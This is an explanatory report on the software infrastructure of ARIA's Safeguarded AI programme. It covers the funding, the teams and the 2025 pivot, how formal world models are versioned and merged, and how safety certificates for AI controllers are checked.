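# The Backend of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: software for versioning, sharing and checking formal world models

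## What ARIA asked for and how it funded the work

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious science and engineering. Parliament created ARIA, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it. According to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, each programme costs £50–80 million, and its Programme Director has creative control over whom to fund and how.

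The programme started in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. Its original aim was to let AI systems run things like power grids and supply chains with mathematical guarantees about how rarely they would cause harm. Such guarantees need software to store the mathematical models, track changes to them and check proofs about them. ARIA called this software the Backend and numbered it TA1.2 (TA stands for "technical area"). Since May 2026 ARIA has called it "Infrastructure".

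### The gatekeeper workflow

The programme grew out of a thesis by its first director, the software engineer David "davidad" Dalrymple. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objected to the two usual ways of testing an AI model before release. In an evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to the model and count the unsafe answers. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can. Both methods can find faults, but neither gives much confidence that none exist, because the public will prompt the model in ways nobody tried and build it into larger programs nobody tested. Dalrymple turned to proof because he wanted to establish that the probability of harm stays below a set limit for every member of an infinite family of starting conditions, which testing can't do.

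In Dalrymple's scheme, a proof is about a *formal world model*, a mathematical description of a system's possible states and how they change, precise enough for a computer to reason about. For an electricity grid, the state might be the load on every line and the output of every generator. Dalrymple wanted such models to handle both ordinary probabilities and unknowns that nobody can assign a probability to. He also wanted models from different fields to connect, since a lockdown in an epidemic model changes electricity demand in a grid model.

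A *specification* is a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. His example limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have come to no harm had the controller done nothing. A *proof certificate* is data that lets a simple, trusted program, the *proof checker*, confirm a claim without repeating the search that found it. The claims typically have this shape:

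if A(x(t₀)), then p₁ ≤ Pr[B(x(t₁))] ≤ p₂

Here x(t) is the state of the system at time t, A is a condition on the starting state, and B is a condition on a later state. For a power grid, A might be that every line is within its rated load at noon, and B that some line is overloaded at one o'clock. The guarantee is then the upper limit, p₂.

Experts and AI assistants first write the model together. An assistant might pull line capacities out of a spreadsheet, find that two are inconsistent, and propose a small change to the model, called a patch. People and other AI systems then discuss the patch, much as programmers review each other's code. Teams of people audit the model and the specification. Next, AI systems train a controller and search for a certificate that it meets the specification when acting inside the model. If the checker rejects the certificate, it should return a counterexample,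 which goes back into training. Operators deploy the controller only once the checker has accepted the certificate. After deployment, software compares incoming measurements with the model, and a more cautious backup controller can take over. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

He was not sure that AI systems could find full proofs of this kind, so he allowed a weaker certificate as a fallback. This is the recorded trace of a randomised calculation that is guaranteed to approach the right answer if it runs long enough. A program checks the certificate by confirming that the random numbers came from a verifiable public source and that the trace is valid.

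The checker can catch a bad proof but not a bad model, because it checks the proof only against the model it is given. Dalrymple therefore insisted on human audit and on a language that people can read. Version control matters for the same reason. A grid model needs constant updating, for instance as households install solar panels, and many contributors will edit it at once. They will want to *branch* (start a separate line of changes) and later *merge* (combine two lines). A certificate that was valid before a merge may no longer be valid after it. Worse, two patches that auditors approved separately can combine into a model that no auditor has seen. The platform therefore has to connect its version history to its proof checking, which ordinary tools for storing source code do not do.

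### Three lists of requirements

ARIA has described the Backend in Dalrymple's thesis, in a call for proposals dated 11 February 2025 (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, 2025), and in the May 2026 thesis by Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann (*Safeguarded AI*). These descriptions differ enough that a tool could fit one well and another badly.

| | Dalrymple, 2024 | ARIA, February 2025 | Ammann, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
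| Main users | Experts with AI "copilots"; machine-learning training loops | People and AI assistants working together | Many AI agents in parallel |
| Storage and versions | Distributed version control for models and specifications | The same, on principles from database theory | Structured objects in place of text files; native branching and merging; a local copy for each agent |
| Checking | Interface for checking in neural networks with proofs about them | Type checking; proof checking in several formats; the neural-network interface at a later stage | Writes conditional on proofs; incremental, parallel checking |
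| Failed checks | Counterexamples or informative errors | The same | Counterexamples that feed the next search; merge conflicts that name the violated constraint |
| Security | Not listed | Hardened cryptography; capability-based permissions | Not listed |
| Special computation | Not listed | Category-theoretic operations on GPUs | Not listed |
| Verified compilation | Stretch goal | Possible, if the teams have capacity | Not listed |

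The 2025 entries included type checking, which catches expressions that make no sense, such as a model that uses an amount of electricity where it needs a number of vaccine doses. They also included capability-based permissions, under which a user or program holds an unforgeable token for a particular action on a particular object. An AI assistant could therefore have the right to propose changes to one part of a model and no rights anywhere else. The proof formats ranged from the output of automated solvers to Lean 4, a widely used language for writing machine-checked mathematics. ARIA also named the double colimit, an operation from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures and how they fit together. It belongs to a family of constructions that glue structures along their shared parts, as a modeller does when joining an epidemic model to a grid model.

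Verified compilation, the stretch goal, addresses a gap at the end of the workflow. A proof concerns a mathematical function, and an error in turning that function into the executable file an operator runs can break the guarantee even when the proof is correct. Dalrymple wanted high assurance that the deployed program computes exactly the function that the checker verified.

For the interactive side, ARIA pointed in 2025 to the software behind Cursor and Windsurf, code editors with built-in AI assistants. That comparison puts a person at the keyboard with an AI helping. Fifteen months later Ammann started from the premise that existing proof software suits human users and cannot serve large numbers of AI agents working on proofs far bigger than any so far. She listed five desiderata:

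- *Machine-native representation.* The platform stores programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects, so that an AI model can query and edit the structure directly.
- *Versioned, structured collaboration.* Merges operate on those objects, and the platform keeps dead ends as well as successes, as a record of where each result came from.
- *Proof-aware writes.* The database accepts a change only if the required proof or constraint check succeeds, so every theorem in it is true provided that the checker and its axioms are sound. Adding a fact should not force a re-check of everything else.
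- *Fast, parallel checking.* The checker runs close to the AI model, possibly on the same hardware, so that agents can propose, fail and try again quickly.
- *Local-first execution.* Each agent works on its own copy, which synchronises later, and no agent waits for another or for the network.

Ammann also asked for the platform to store certificates next to the models they certify, with counterexamples available whenever a certificate fails. This keeps much of the 2024 idea. Surprisingly, her five points omit security. She does raise privacy, but under a different technical area and as an open research question about how to let an outsider check a certificate without seeing the sensitive data behind it. She presents the five points as high-level current thinking, so the 2025 security requirements may still stand in the teams' contracts. A builder would be reckless to drop them, because a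 store that many agents can write to, and whose contents operators treat as ground truth, is an obvious target for attackers.

### The 2025 call and the teams

In 2024 Dalrymple planned to hire one or two software firms with strong mathematics to work out the requirements with the theory researchers. If that went well, a much larger award to build the software would follow. ARIA had changed the plan by the time it opened the call. It offered £14.2 million, about a quarter of the programme's budget, for the Backend and TA1.3 (human-computer interfaces) together. It expected to fund three to six teams across the two areas and set no limit per project. According to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call for British applicants, ARIA would pay up to the full cost of a project.

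Backend projects were to run for 27 months and interface projects for 30, starting in early June 2025. The Backend work would therefore end around September 2027, a few months before the whole programme closes. After 12 months, ARIA could continue, redirect or close each project at a "go/no-go" decision.

ARIA set unusually open licence terms. Teams must release software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, so users can choose either, and publish everything else under a Creative Commons attribution licence. Any patents come under a non-aggression pledge. ARIA's reasons were political as well as practical. It hoped the platform would one day let many parties verify that AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms, and rival states or companies will not rely on a checker they cannot inspect.

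ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists the Backend and interface teams together under the label "Platform". The list below follows Longterm Wiki's *Grant* records, which are second-hand and need some care. The wiki dates the grants to January and September 2024, which cannot be right because the call did not yet exist, and its automated check marked one of the records "unverifiable".

For the Backend (TA1.2):

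- Obsidian Systems, a software company specialising in type theory and formal methods, coordinates the work. In *Rigorous engineering for the AI frontier*, Obsidian Systems itself advertises multi-year work on Safeguarded AI, though it does not mention the coordinating role.
- The Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory, develops CatColab, an environment for collaborative modelling that Ammann cites in her thesis.
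- Adjoint Labs has an award of its own.
- Zeroth Research works with Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, Italy.
- University College London works with Hellas AI.

For the interfaces (TA1.3):

- HASH is a start-up whose chief executive and chief technology officer also lead a Safeguarded AI project on pharmaceutical supply chains.
- Ink & Switch, an independent research lab, works with the University of Cambridge on a project called GAIOS, under Peter van Hardenberg and Martin Kleppmann.
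- The University of Michigan's project, which Longterm Wiki credits to Cyrus Omar, Andrew Blinn and Thomas Porter, concerns collaboration with AI agents in a type-theoretic programming environment.

If the list is accurate, ARIA made eight awards, though it had expected to fund at most six teams. More teams bring more specialist skill, which ARIA said it wanted because it did not expect any one applicant to be able to build the whole Backend. They also create more interfaces between pieces of software that had no agreed common data format yet.

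The go/no-go decision was due around June 2026. ARIA reports no outcome on its programme page, and the evidence that the teams passed is indirect and predates the due date. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that ARIA had already committed all the money for tooling, and ARIA had said some months earlier that the tooling teams' contracts would not change.

### The pivot of November 2025

When ARIA wrote the 2025 call, it expected the Backend to have users besides the theory researchers. It planned to give £18 million through Technical Area 2, machine learning, to a single non-profit organisation, which would adapt leading AI models to write world models, find certificates and train verifiable controllers. That organisation's training software would have been the Backend's heaviest user.

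Dalrymple announced on 28 November 2025, in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that he had stopped the selection. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. He said that he would more likely than not have picked no winner. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not just stop, he quickly agreed.

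Ammann later confirmed that the £18 million went to tooling, but did not say how it was divided among the Backend, the theory and the interfaces. The scope grew along with the budget. Dalrymple had designed the toolkit for controllers of physical systems, but after the pivot he also wanted it to support software and hardware verification and the auditing of groups of AI agents. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure that communicates over the open internet.

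There was also a political reason, which Ammann states more plainly than Dalrymple did. The 2024 thesis depended on governments and companies agreeing to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks they are less likely to agree in time, and has turned the programme towards making society more resilient to AI that arrives without gatekeepers. The platform still suits the programme fairly well, because verified software needs versioned specifications and trusted checkers just as a grid controller does. But much of the case for the Backend changed between 2024, when it was one component of a proposed worldwide safety regime, and 2026, when it was a general tool for producing verified artefacts quickly.

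ARIA then cancelled the next round of cyber-physical applications in favour of cybersecurity and renumbered the areas. As a result, "TA2" means applications in documents from 2026, but the cancelled machine-learning work in older ones. The only call not marked as archived on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page is for teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and it accepts proposals on a rolling basis. ARIA no longer funds new applicants to build the Backend itself.

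The leadership changed between the pivot and the new thesis. Dalrymple became Technical Advisor, and Ammann, who had been the programme's Technical Specialist since before it began, became Programme Director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists her in that post. When ARIA announced the change, it said that the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. The five desiderata came later, so the Backend teams are working under agreements that predate the list most people will now use to judge them.

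### Software for a language still in draft

ARIA defined the Backend as a professional-grade implementation of a mathematical language that did not exist in February 2025 and still had no finished definition in May 2026. The theory teams (TA1.1) are responsible for writing the language. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of theory projects, their task includes the data structures that a version control system would store. Even the most basic engineering decision, the file format, therefore depends on their work.

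The theory teams are supposed to produce one dissertation-length definition between them. Their 22 projects have had very different starting points: Petri nets, event structures, string diagrams, double categories and several kinds of probabilistic logic. By August 2026 ARIA had marked 15 projects as active and seven as closed. The closed ones include an Edinburgh project on the "core representation" for the whole programme, though "closed" may only mean that a project finished on schedule. But Ammann, writing almost a year after the Backend teams were due to start, still described the common language as something the programme aims to deliver. She compared it to the relational model of 1970, which later became the basis for the database language SQL. The comparison fits the scale of the ambition, but it also shows that foundations of this sort can take years to turn into products.

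ARIA designed the call around the problem. The teams' first task was to write a detailed requirements document with the theory researchers, and the 12-month decision would depend on how well they did this. ARIA told applicants it did not want technical designs for "a set of requirements that doesn't exist yet". It said it would choose teams on their track record and ways of thinking, and the project plan they submitted would mostly list who was available to work. The theorists and engineers would meet at roughly quarterly workshops.

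These precautions are sensible, but they protect ARIA's money better than its schedule. A team could pass the 12-month test with a good document and no working software, and would then have 15 months to build a platform on a theory that might still be changing. ARIA had also planned to measure the Backend against two sets of requirements, one from the theorists and one from the machine-learning group, but since the pivot there is no machine-learning group to write the second.

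The risk is lower because much of the Backend never depended on the new language. Cryptography, permissions and checkers for existing proof formats can all go ahead without it. The GPU operations are at more risk, because double colimits matter mainly if the theorists settle on double categories, which only some of the 22 projects use. The 2026 desiderata depend on the theory least. An engineer could satisfy all five for Lean, an existing language, and have a useful product without implementing any of the theory ARIA commissioned.

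## Storing, branching and merging formal models

How a platform stores a model determines which edits the platform can recognise and combine. A small epidemic model shows why. It is a *Petri net*, a diagram of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. Each token is a person, and the places are S (susceptible), I (infected) and R (recovered). The transition *infect* takes one person from S and one from I and puts two people into I. *Recover* moves one person from I to R. The net starts with 1,000 people, and neither transition creates or removes anyone, so S + I + R is always 1,000. In the programme's online notebook, ARIA (2026) lists this conservation property among the guarantees that follow from a net's structure.

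### Text, trees or graphs

Text files are the obvious starting point because people can read them, every programming tool accepts them, and Git, the version control system most programmers use, handles them well. But Git compares files line by line, which is a poor guide to what an edit means. *Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* (David Jaz Myers, Topos Institute, 2024) gives the example of a table stored as comma-separated text. One person adds a row at the bottom while another adds a column at the end. The new column changes every line, so Git reports a conflict over the whole new row, although the two edits overlap in only one cell.

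Git can also miss a conflict, which is more dangerous. Suppose one modeller branches the epidemic model and adds a place V for vaccinated people, with a transition *vaccinate* from S to V. On another branch, a colleague adds a separate file with the law I = 1,000 − S − R to compute infections quickly. Each edit is correct on its own branch, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict because they touch different files. If S = 600, I = 50, R = 150 and V = 200, the law gives 1,000 − 600 − 150 = 250 infected people instead of 50, because it counts the vaccinated as infected. A controller that allocated hospital beds from this figure would plan for five times the actual number of patients.

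Spacing no longer matters in a syntax tree, the nested structure that a compiler builds from text. An expression like 1,000 − S − R fits naturally into a tree, but a Petri net does not, because *infect* and *vaccinate* both use S. The tree has to copy S or refer to it by name, and a reference by name breaks when somebody renames S.

A typed graph stores places, transitions and the arrows between them as separate objects with permanent identifiers. The types prevent invalid connections, such as an arrow from one place directly to another. In *Structured Version Control for Scientific Models*, Owen Lynch (2023) argued that scientific models need both graphs and trees. Relabelling the variables should not change a model, so line-by-line comparison is unsuitable. Models also contain nested expressions and other models, which fit badly into database tables. His team's modelling software used *acsets*,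 in-memory databases with a mathematical schema. In *Structured Version Control via Combinatorial Data Structures*, Lynch (2023) reported that acsets could not store even the model's name and did not support recursive structures.

In *Formal and Informal Collaboration*, a talk at Dalrymple's second ARIA workshop, Lynch (2024) advised builders to version only the source of truth and cache whatever a computer can recompute from it. The source might be the model itself, a textual description, a diagram that combines other models, or a random search together with its seed. In the epidemic example, the store would keep the net, the law and the starting numbers, and a computer would recompute the simulations from them.

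A store can check a law or an assumption only if it contains it as an explicit statement. In the Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024), Lynch contrasts declarative models, which contain such statements, with "analysis recipes", scripts that calculate an answer but leave their assumptions in the documentation. For example, a rocket simulation may assume that a fin is perfectly rigid, and nobody will know to rerun it when the fin turns out to bend.

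### Recording changes and branching

Git saves a snapshot at each commit and works out the differences afterwards. If a modeller renames R to "Recovered", the snapshots show only that one name disappeared and another appeared. A version control system can instead record the rename itself. Edwards and Petricek (2025), in *Baseline*, built version control for structured data that records operations in this way. These include schema changes and refactorings, which reorganise data without changing what it means. The system can still compare and merge fine details after someone has restructured the data around them.

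Recorded operations can also include the reasons for each change. Lynch imagined a history showing that Eve changed a constant from 3.0 to 5.0 on Thursday, with a link to the lab measurements that prompted her. An auditor of a vaccination model would want to know which assumptions went into a result, who made them and why, and how much the answer would change without them. Lynch wanted a reader of any result to be able to find this out.

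However, every editor has to produce operations. An AI agent that rewrites a whole file produces none, so the platform has to compare snapshots instead. A builder who expects agents to write text will need a good comparison algorithm even if other editors produce operations.

In Lynch's 2023 design, each commit holds a patch and a pointer to the previous commit. The software rebuilds a model by applying the patches in order to an empty one. It stores each commit under a hash (a fingerprint of its content), so two computers can synchronise by exchanging only the commits each one lacks. A branch is a name that points to a commit, as in Git, and takes up almost no storage. Lynch would also log every change to where a branch points, so that the old history survives when somebody rewrites the branch.

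Live editing, in which everyone types into one shared document, is easier to build than branching. Lynch objects that people can then work on one model with different assumptions and never notice. A branch keeps the disagreement visible and also lets people try an idea and throw it away. Ink & Switch (2024) ran an experiment on whether writers could benefit from this too.

### Merging as gluing

To merge two branches, the software first has to work out which parts correspond. If the parts have permanent identifiers, it can easily list those that appear in one version but not the other. Otherwise it has to search for the best match, and the places in two ten-place nets can be paired in 3,628,800 ways.

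A *structured merge* then combines the parts of the models and their relations. Call the common ancestor B and the two edited models A and C. Let f send each part of B to the same part in A, and let g do the same for C. The merged model is

P = (A ⊔ C) / ~, where f(b) ~ g(b) for every part b of B

The symbol ⊔ means "put side by side", and dividing by ~ means gluing together the parts that ~ relates. P is called the *pushout* of A and C along B. Suppose one branch adds V and *vaccinate*, while another adds a hospital place H and a transition *admit* from I to H. Side by side, the two nets have eight places and six transitions. Gluing the duplicate copies of S, I, R, *infect* and *recover* leaves five places and four transitions. The merged net adds both edits to the original and nothing else, and the order of merging makes no difference.

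This works well for additions because both edited models still contain the whole ancestor. If both branches add a place for vaccinated people, though, the merged net has two such places, since nothing in the ancestor connects them. Lynch wanted this behaviour, and it is probably the right default, but a person will have to notice the duplicate and combine the two.

Deletions break the construction. If one branch deletes R, f has nothing to map it to. Lynch proposed keeping two sets of identifiers, one for every part that has ever existed and one for the deleted parts. Deleting R adds it to the second set. Both sets only grow, and a merge takes the union of each. But if the other branch has added a transition *wane*, which moves people from R back to S as their immunity fades, the merged model contains a transition whose input place has been deleted. The software has to restore R, drop *wane*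 or ask someone, and the union doesn't determine which.

When each place has a permanent identifier, renaming it only changes its label. But two branches can give the same place different labels. Epidemiologists read R as either "recovered" or "removed", which includes the dead. If each branch picks a different reading, gluing can't make the two labels equal. For plain values such as labels and numbers, Lynch added a value, ⊥, that represents a conflict. More generally, he suggested letting stored models contain unresolved conflicts, as the version control system Pijul allows, so that a merge always produces something a person can repair later.

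Merging is harder still when one branch restructures the model. If one branch splits I into mild and severe cases, every transition that another branch attached to I must be reattached to one or both of the new groups. Lynch left the related problem of changing schemas open in 2023. That problem is one reason to prefer recording operations, as Edwards and Petricek do.

### Naming the broken law

In the original epidemic example, gluing the vaccination branch and the law branch together gives a pushout with four places, three transitions and the law. This model is well-formed but has the same error as the text merge. To catch this error, the store also has to link the law to the places that appear in it and check the law against the merged net.

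To check this law, the software only has to calculate how much each transition changes S + I + R, because I = 1,000 − S − R is another way of writing S + I + R = 1,000.

| Transition | Effect of one firing | Change in S + I + R |
|---|---|---|
| *infect* | S falls by 1, I rises by 1 | 0 |
| *recover* | I falls by 1, R rises by 1 | 0 |
| *vaccinate* | S falls by 1, V rises by 1 | −1 |

If every change were zero and the starting total were 1,000, the law would hold in every state the net could reach. The −1 identifies the culprit, and the store could report:

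> The law S + I + R = 1,000 fails after this merge because the transition *vaccinate*, from the vaccination branch, lowers the total by 1 each time it fires. For example, when S = 600, I = 50, R = 150 and V = 200, S + I + R is only 800.

Ammann's 2026 requirements include conflict messages of this kind. The likely repair is S + I + R + V = 1,000, which gives the correct 50 infections. Software could suggest it, but whoever wrote the law should confirm it. If the new transition had represented people moving abroad, the right repair might have been to let the population change.

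Most laws will be harder to check. Other guarantees in ARIA's notebook, such as proof that a net can never reach a given bad state, depend on listing every reachable state. This is impossible when tokens carry continuous quantities like temperature, and the notebook describes formal guarantees for such models as an open research problem.

### Copies that agree and are still wrong

In the merges described so far, one computer does the merging, but on a local-first platform every computer must merge the edits itself and reach the same result as the others. The usual tool is a *conflict-free replicated data type* (CRDT), a data structure whose copies people can edit separately and that become identical once all the edits have been exchanged. Lynch's two growing sets are a simple case, because a union gives the same result in any order and however often a computer repeats it.

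Automerge, an open-source library that Ink & Switch helps to develop, tracks versions of whole documents. According to Ink & Switch, it keeps every change made to a document, computes exact differences between any two points in the history, and can clone a document and merge the clones later. Agents can keep working offline while their changes queue, so the central server is no longer a bottleneck for a platform with thousands of agents.

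The drawback, as Obsidian Systems explains in its design notes, is that the software must deal with simultaneous edits after they are made. Suppose one agent adds *vaccinate* on its copy while another adds the law. After they synchronise, both copies contain the same four places and the same false law. A CRDT guarantees only that the copies agree, so their shared content may not make sense. The agreement can hide the error, because nobody sees two versions that differ.

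Having each copy refuse edits that break a law would also fail, because the copies would never match. The first agent already has *vaccinate* and would reject the law, while the second already has the law and would reject *vaccinate*. A sounder design synchronises every edit but marks a version as accepted only after the combined model passes a check, and operators deploy only accepted versions. This is one way to reconcile local-first copies with ARIA's demand for proof-aware writes.

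Automerge's July 2026 update reported many fixes to historical comparisons and conflict handling, and initial work on recording who wrote each commit (Automerge, 2026). It also mentioned Coln, a proof assistant that reuses Automerge's storage engine and that its developers describe as "Automerge for acsets". Coln could combine typed graphs with local-first copies, but it is far from ready for use.

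### Deriving the rules from the type

Someone still has to write rules for comparing and merging each kind of model, and a platform for many sciences would need many of them. In November 2024, Myers proposed computing these rules from a file's *type*, the formal description of what the file may contain.

He starts with a type F and two files, f and f′, that fit it. From F, the software computes another type, Diff F f f′, whose members are all the permitted ways to change f into f′. For a file with two fields the answer is what one would expect:

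Diff (A × B) (a, b) (a′, b′) ≅ Diff A a a′ × Diff B b b′

A change to a pair is a change to each half. Larger records work in the same way, field by field.

A merge combines two changes that start from the same file and lead to different results. The two changes form two sides of a square, and the merge completes it by adding a fourth file and a change from each result to that file. Myers treats the completed square as a change between changes, so the machinery that describes edits also describes merges. The same machinery covers changes of type. If a new version of F has an extra field, the change between the two types specifies how old files relate to new ones.

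The idea extends naturally to laws, which Myers's post does not discuss. If the type requires every law in a file to come with a proof, the fourth corner of the square must include those proofs too. No valid fourth corner could contain both *vaccinate* and the unmodified law, so the bad epidemic merge would not exist.

Myers himself raises a serious obstacle. Applied to simple data, the method allows no changes, so *true* can never become *false* and a list can never grow. The designer has to add each permitted change to the type. That requires higher inductive types, a feature that Narya, the experimental proof assistant he wanted to use, did not have at the time. The designer must also add many of the merges by hand.

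Myers argues that permitting no changes by default is an advantage, because the type then shows exactly what people may edit. One type of text could allow any change, another only insertions, and a third only changes by Alice. A modeller could lock the total population and leave the infection rate editable. This is attractive for a platform with many untrusted agents, but Myers offered it as a research idea, a standard for designing version control software and proving it correct. A team would still have to write that software.

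### What CatColab does today

CatColab, the Topos Institute's modelling environment, is the main working system to come out of this research. A user first chooses a *logic*, a small formal language for one kind of model, such as Petri nets, database schemas or the causal loop diagrams that systems analysts draw. The user then builds a model in a notebook that mixes formal parts with ordinary text. Because users assemble models from formal parts, CatColab never has to recover the structure from text. According to the Topos Institute's *CatColab* page, the software keeps the model strictly separate from simulations and other analyses of it, much as Lynch recommended.

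The first version of CatColab appeared in October 2024. In February 2025, *CatColab 0.2* (Carlson, 2025) announced user accounts, permissions to view or edit, and a way to fill a model, such as a database schema, with data. It listed versioning as a future feature that would let people use someone else's model without being affected by later changes to it.

Version 0.4 followed in January 2026. The Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) describes Petri nets with two kinds of simulation and a check on which states a net can reach. The developers had also replaced plain JSON, a common text format for data, with Automerge documents as the source of truth. Their immediate reason was to support formatted text, which needed Automerge features that JSON lacks, but the change also let CatColab store each document's history.

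The same release let users compose models. In the developers' example, a user imports a general two-variable predator–prey model twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass, and declares that the prey in the first copy and the predator in the second are the same rabbits. This glues the copies along a shared part, as in a pushout. The user names the shared part, whereas a merge finds it in the common ancestor. At first, composition worked only for simpler logics. Version 0.5, in March 2026, extended it to Petri nets, which can share places. A modeller could therefore build the vaccination model by joining a small net with S and V to the original epidemic model at S.

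CatColab 0.6, released in June 2026, extended composition to every logic in the software. The Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) reports that the release also added a visible edit history and an experimental way to import Petri nets from Petrinaut, an editor made by HASH, which is another of ARIA's teams. The Topos Institute blog had announced no later release by 9 November 2026.

| Operation | What CatColab 0.6 offers |
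|---|---|
| History | Yes. Users can undo and redo changes and jump between time-stamped snapshots |
| Branching | No announced feature, although Automerge can clone documents |
| Comparison | No announced view of the differences between two versions, although Automerge can compute them |
| Merging | Automerge combines simultaneous edits to one document; no announced merge of separate branches or report of broken laws |

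The gap is smaller than the table suggests for branching and comparison, because the storage layer already provides much of what they need. Merging needs more, because Automerge tracks the parts of a document but has no information about epidemics. Neither the 0.4 nor the 0.6 announcement describes a way to attach a law such as S + I + R = 1,000 to a Petri net. A user could write the law in a text cell, but it would have the same problem as the separate file in the Git example. Neither announcement mentions the protection against other people's updates that Carlson promised, which matters more now that composition lets one model depend on several others.

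In the README of the Topos Institute's *CatColab* code repository, the developers also warn users not to store anything critical or sensitive. Obsidian Systems has a prototype store, Geomerge, for its Geolog language. According to *Geomerge Public API and Features*, Geomerge checks laws before it commits new data but does not yet have version control.

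## Checking models and proofs as they change

A checker first confirms that a model is well formed, then that it obeys its stated laws, and then that a certificate proves the specification. After an edit, the platform must work out which earlier results to check again.

A small model illustrates all of these checks. A whole number x starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, with equal probability. For example, x could represent the imbalance between supply and demand on a small grid. Reaching 10 or −10 is unsafe, and the specification allows at most a 0.25 probability of this within 20 steps.

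Type checking would reject a rule that adds a place name to x. The model also has a law that the probabilities of the possible moves must add up to 1. If somebody raises the probability of moving up from 0.5 to 0.6 and forgets to lower the other probability, the model passes type checking, since 0.6 and 0.5 are both valid probabilities. The constraint check rejects it because the total is 1.1. A model can pass both checks and still be dangerous, so it also needs a certificate.

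### A certificate for a random walk

One way to find the risk is to count. Of the 1,048,576 possible 20-step paths, 55,792 reach 10 or −10, so the exact risk is about 0.053. But the number of paths doubles with every extra step. A certificate avoids the counting by giving each position a danger score, here B(x) = x²/100. The checker must confirm four conditions:

1. B(x) is never negative.
2. B(x) is at least 1 at every unsafe position.
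3. B is 0 at the starting position.
4. From any safe position, the expected value of B rises by at most 0.01 in one step.

The first three are easy to see. The fourth takes one line of algebra, which covers every x at once:

½ · (x + 1)²/100 + ½ · (x − 1)²/100 = (x² + 1)/100 = B(x) + 0.01

To see why this limits the risk, suppose the walk stops as soon as it reaches 10 or −10. The expected value of B starts at 0 and rises by at most 0.01 a step, so after 20 steps it is at most 0.2. Let p be the probability that the walk has reached an unsafe position by then. B is at least 1 in those runs and never negative in the others, so its expected value is at least p. Therefore p ≤ 0.2, which meets the specification.

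The bound is almost four times the true risk. A larger certificate could give the exact figure by including a table of the risk from each of the 19 safe positions with each number of steps left, 380 entries in all. The checker would confirm that each entry is the average of two entries with one fewer step left. A tighter guarantee can therefore require more storage and checking.

Nothing in the model suggests trying x²/100 as B. Finding a suitable B for a realistic system can take enormous effort, but the checker doesn't have to repeat the search. In her thesis for ARIA, Ammann proposes training neural networks to serve as B for systems where nobody could write a certificate by hand.

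Checking B can still take a lot of computation. If x can take any real value and B is a neural network, testing a million sample points proves nothing about the points in between. A checker can instead divide the space into boxes and bound B on each one, but dividing each of six variables into ten intervals produces a million boxes.

### What an edit breaks

Suppose an engineer changes the step from ±1 to ±2. The average of (x + 2)² and (x − 2)² is x² + 4, so B now rises by 0.04 per step on average and condition 4 fails. The checker can return x = 0 as a counterexample, where the expected score after one step is 0.04 but the certificate allows only 0.01. Raising the allowance to 0.04 makes the certificate valid again, but it also raises the bound to 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, above the permitted 0.25.

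The counterexample refutes the certificate but does not show that the system is unsafe, since x = 0 is the safest position. A bound of 0.8 does not show this either, because the actual risk could still be small. Here the exact risk is about 0.53, so no certificate can prove that the system meets the specification, and the engineer has to change the system. An AI agent that receives only "x = 0" can't tell whether to look for a better certificate or a better design, so a useful platform would also search for actual runs that end in harm.

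Other edits affect other conditions:

| Edit to the original model | What the checker must redo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rename x | Nothing, if x has a permanent identifier | Bound stays at 0.2 |
| Extend the period from 20 to 30 steps | The final multiplication | Bound becomes 0.3, too weak to prove the 0.25 limit, although the exact risk is only about 0.14 |
| Lower the unsafe limit from 10 to 8 | Condition 2 | Fails at x = 8, where B is only 0.64 |
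| Change the step to ±2 | Condition 4 | Fails at x = 0 |

To recheck only the conditions affected by a change, the platform has to record which parts of the model each condition depends on. Recording too many dependencies leads to needless checks, but missing one is much worse because the platform could keep a certificate that no longer holds.

### Formats for different claims

ARIA's 2025 call named several proof formats because no single one suits every claim.

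| Format | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| SMT-LIB and Alethe | No values satisfy a given set of constraints; SMT-LIB states the problem and Alethe records the solver's proof |
| eRHL | How the expected results of two probabilistic programs compare, such as a controller and a do-nothing alternative |
| Neural barrier certificates | A system avoids its unsafe states, with a neural network as B |
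| Certificates of positivity | A polynomial is never negative, as when x² − 2x + 1 is rewritten as (x − 1)² |
| Branch-and-bound certificates | A quantity stays within a limit over a whole region, by splitting the region and bounding each piece |
| Lean 4 | Any theorem that someone can state and prove in Lean |

One guarantee may need several of these. For the random walk, a Lean proof could show in general that the four conditions imply the bound, and a certificate of positivity could establish condition 4. Users then also have to trust the software that connects the two. If that software passes the wrong polynomial to the certificate checker, the guarantee can be false even though both proofs are correct.

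### Geolog

Several ARIA teams are building geolog, a language and database in which checking a proof and checking a database constraint are the same operation. Lynch (2026) warned in *An introduction to the geolog project* that it has "ambitious goals and some controversial theses". Ink & Switch lists geolog among its three main goals for the programme and plans to add end-to-end encrypted copying and capability-based permissions, which would restore some of the security that Ammann's five points leave out.

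A geolog user writes a *theory*, which lists kinds of objects and the laws they obey, and then an *instance*, which is data that must obey those laws. The laws are written in *geometric logic*, where each law has the form "if these facts hold, then those facts hold". The conclusion can be that something exists or that one of several alternatives is true, but it can't contain "not".

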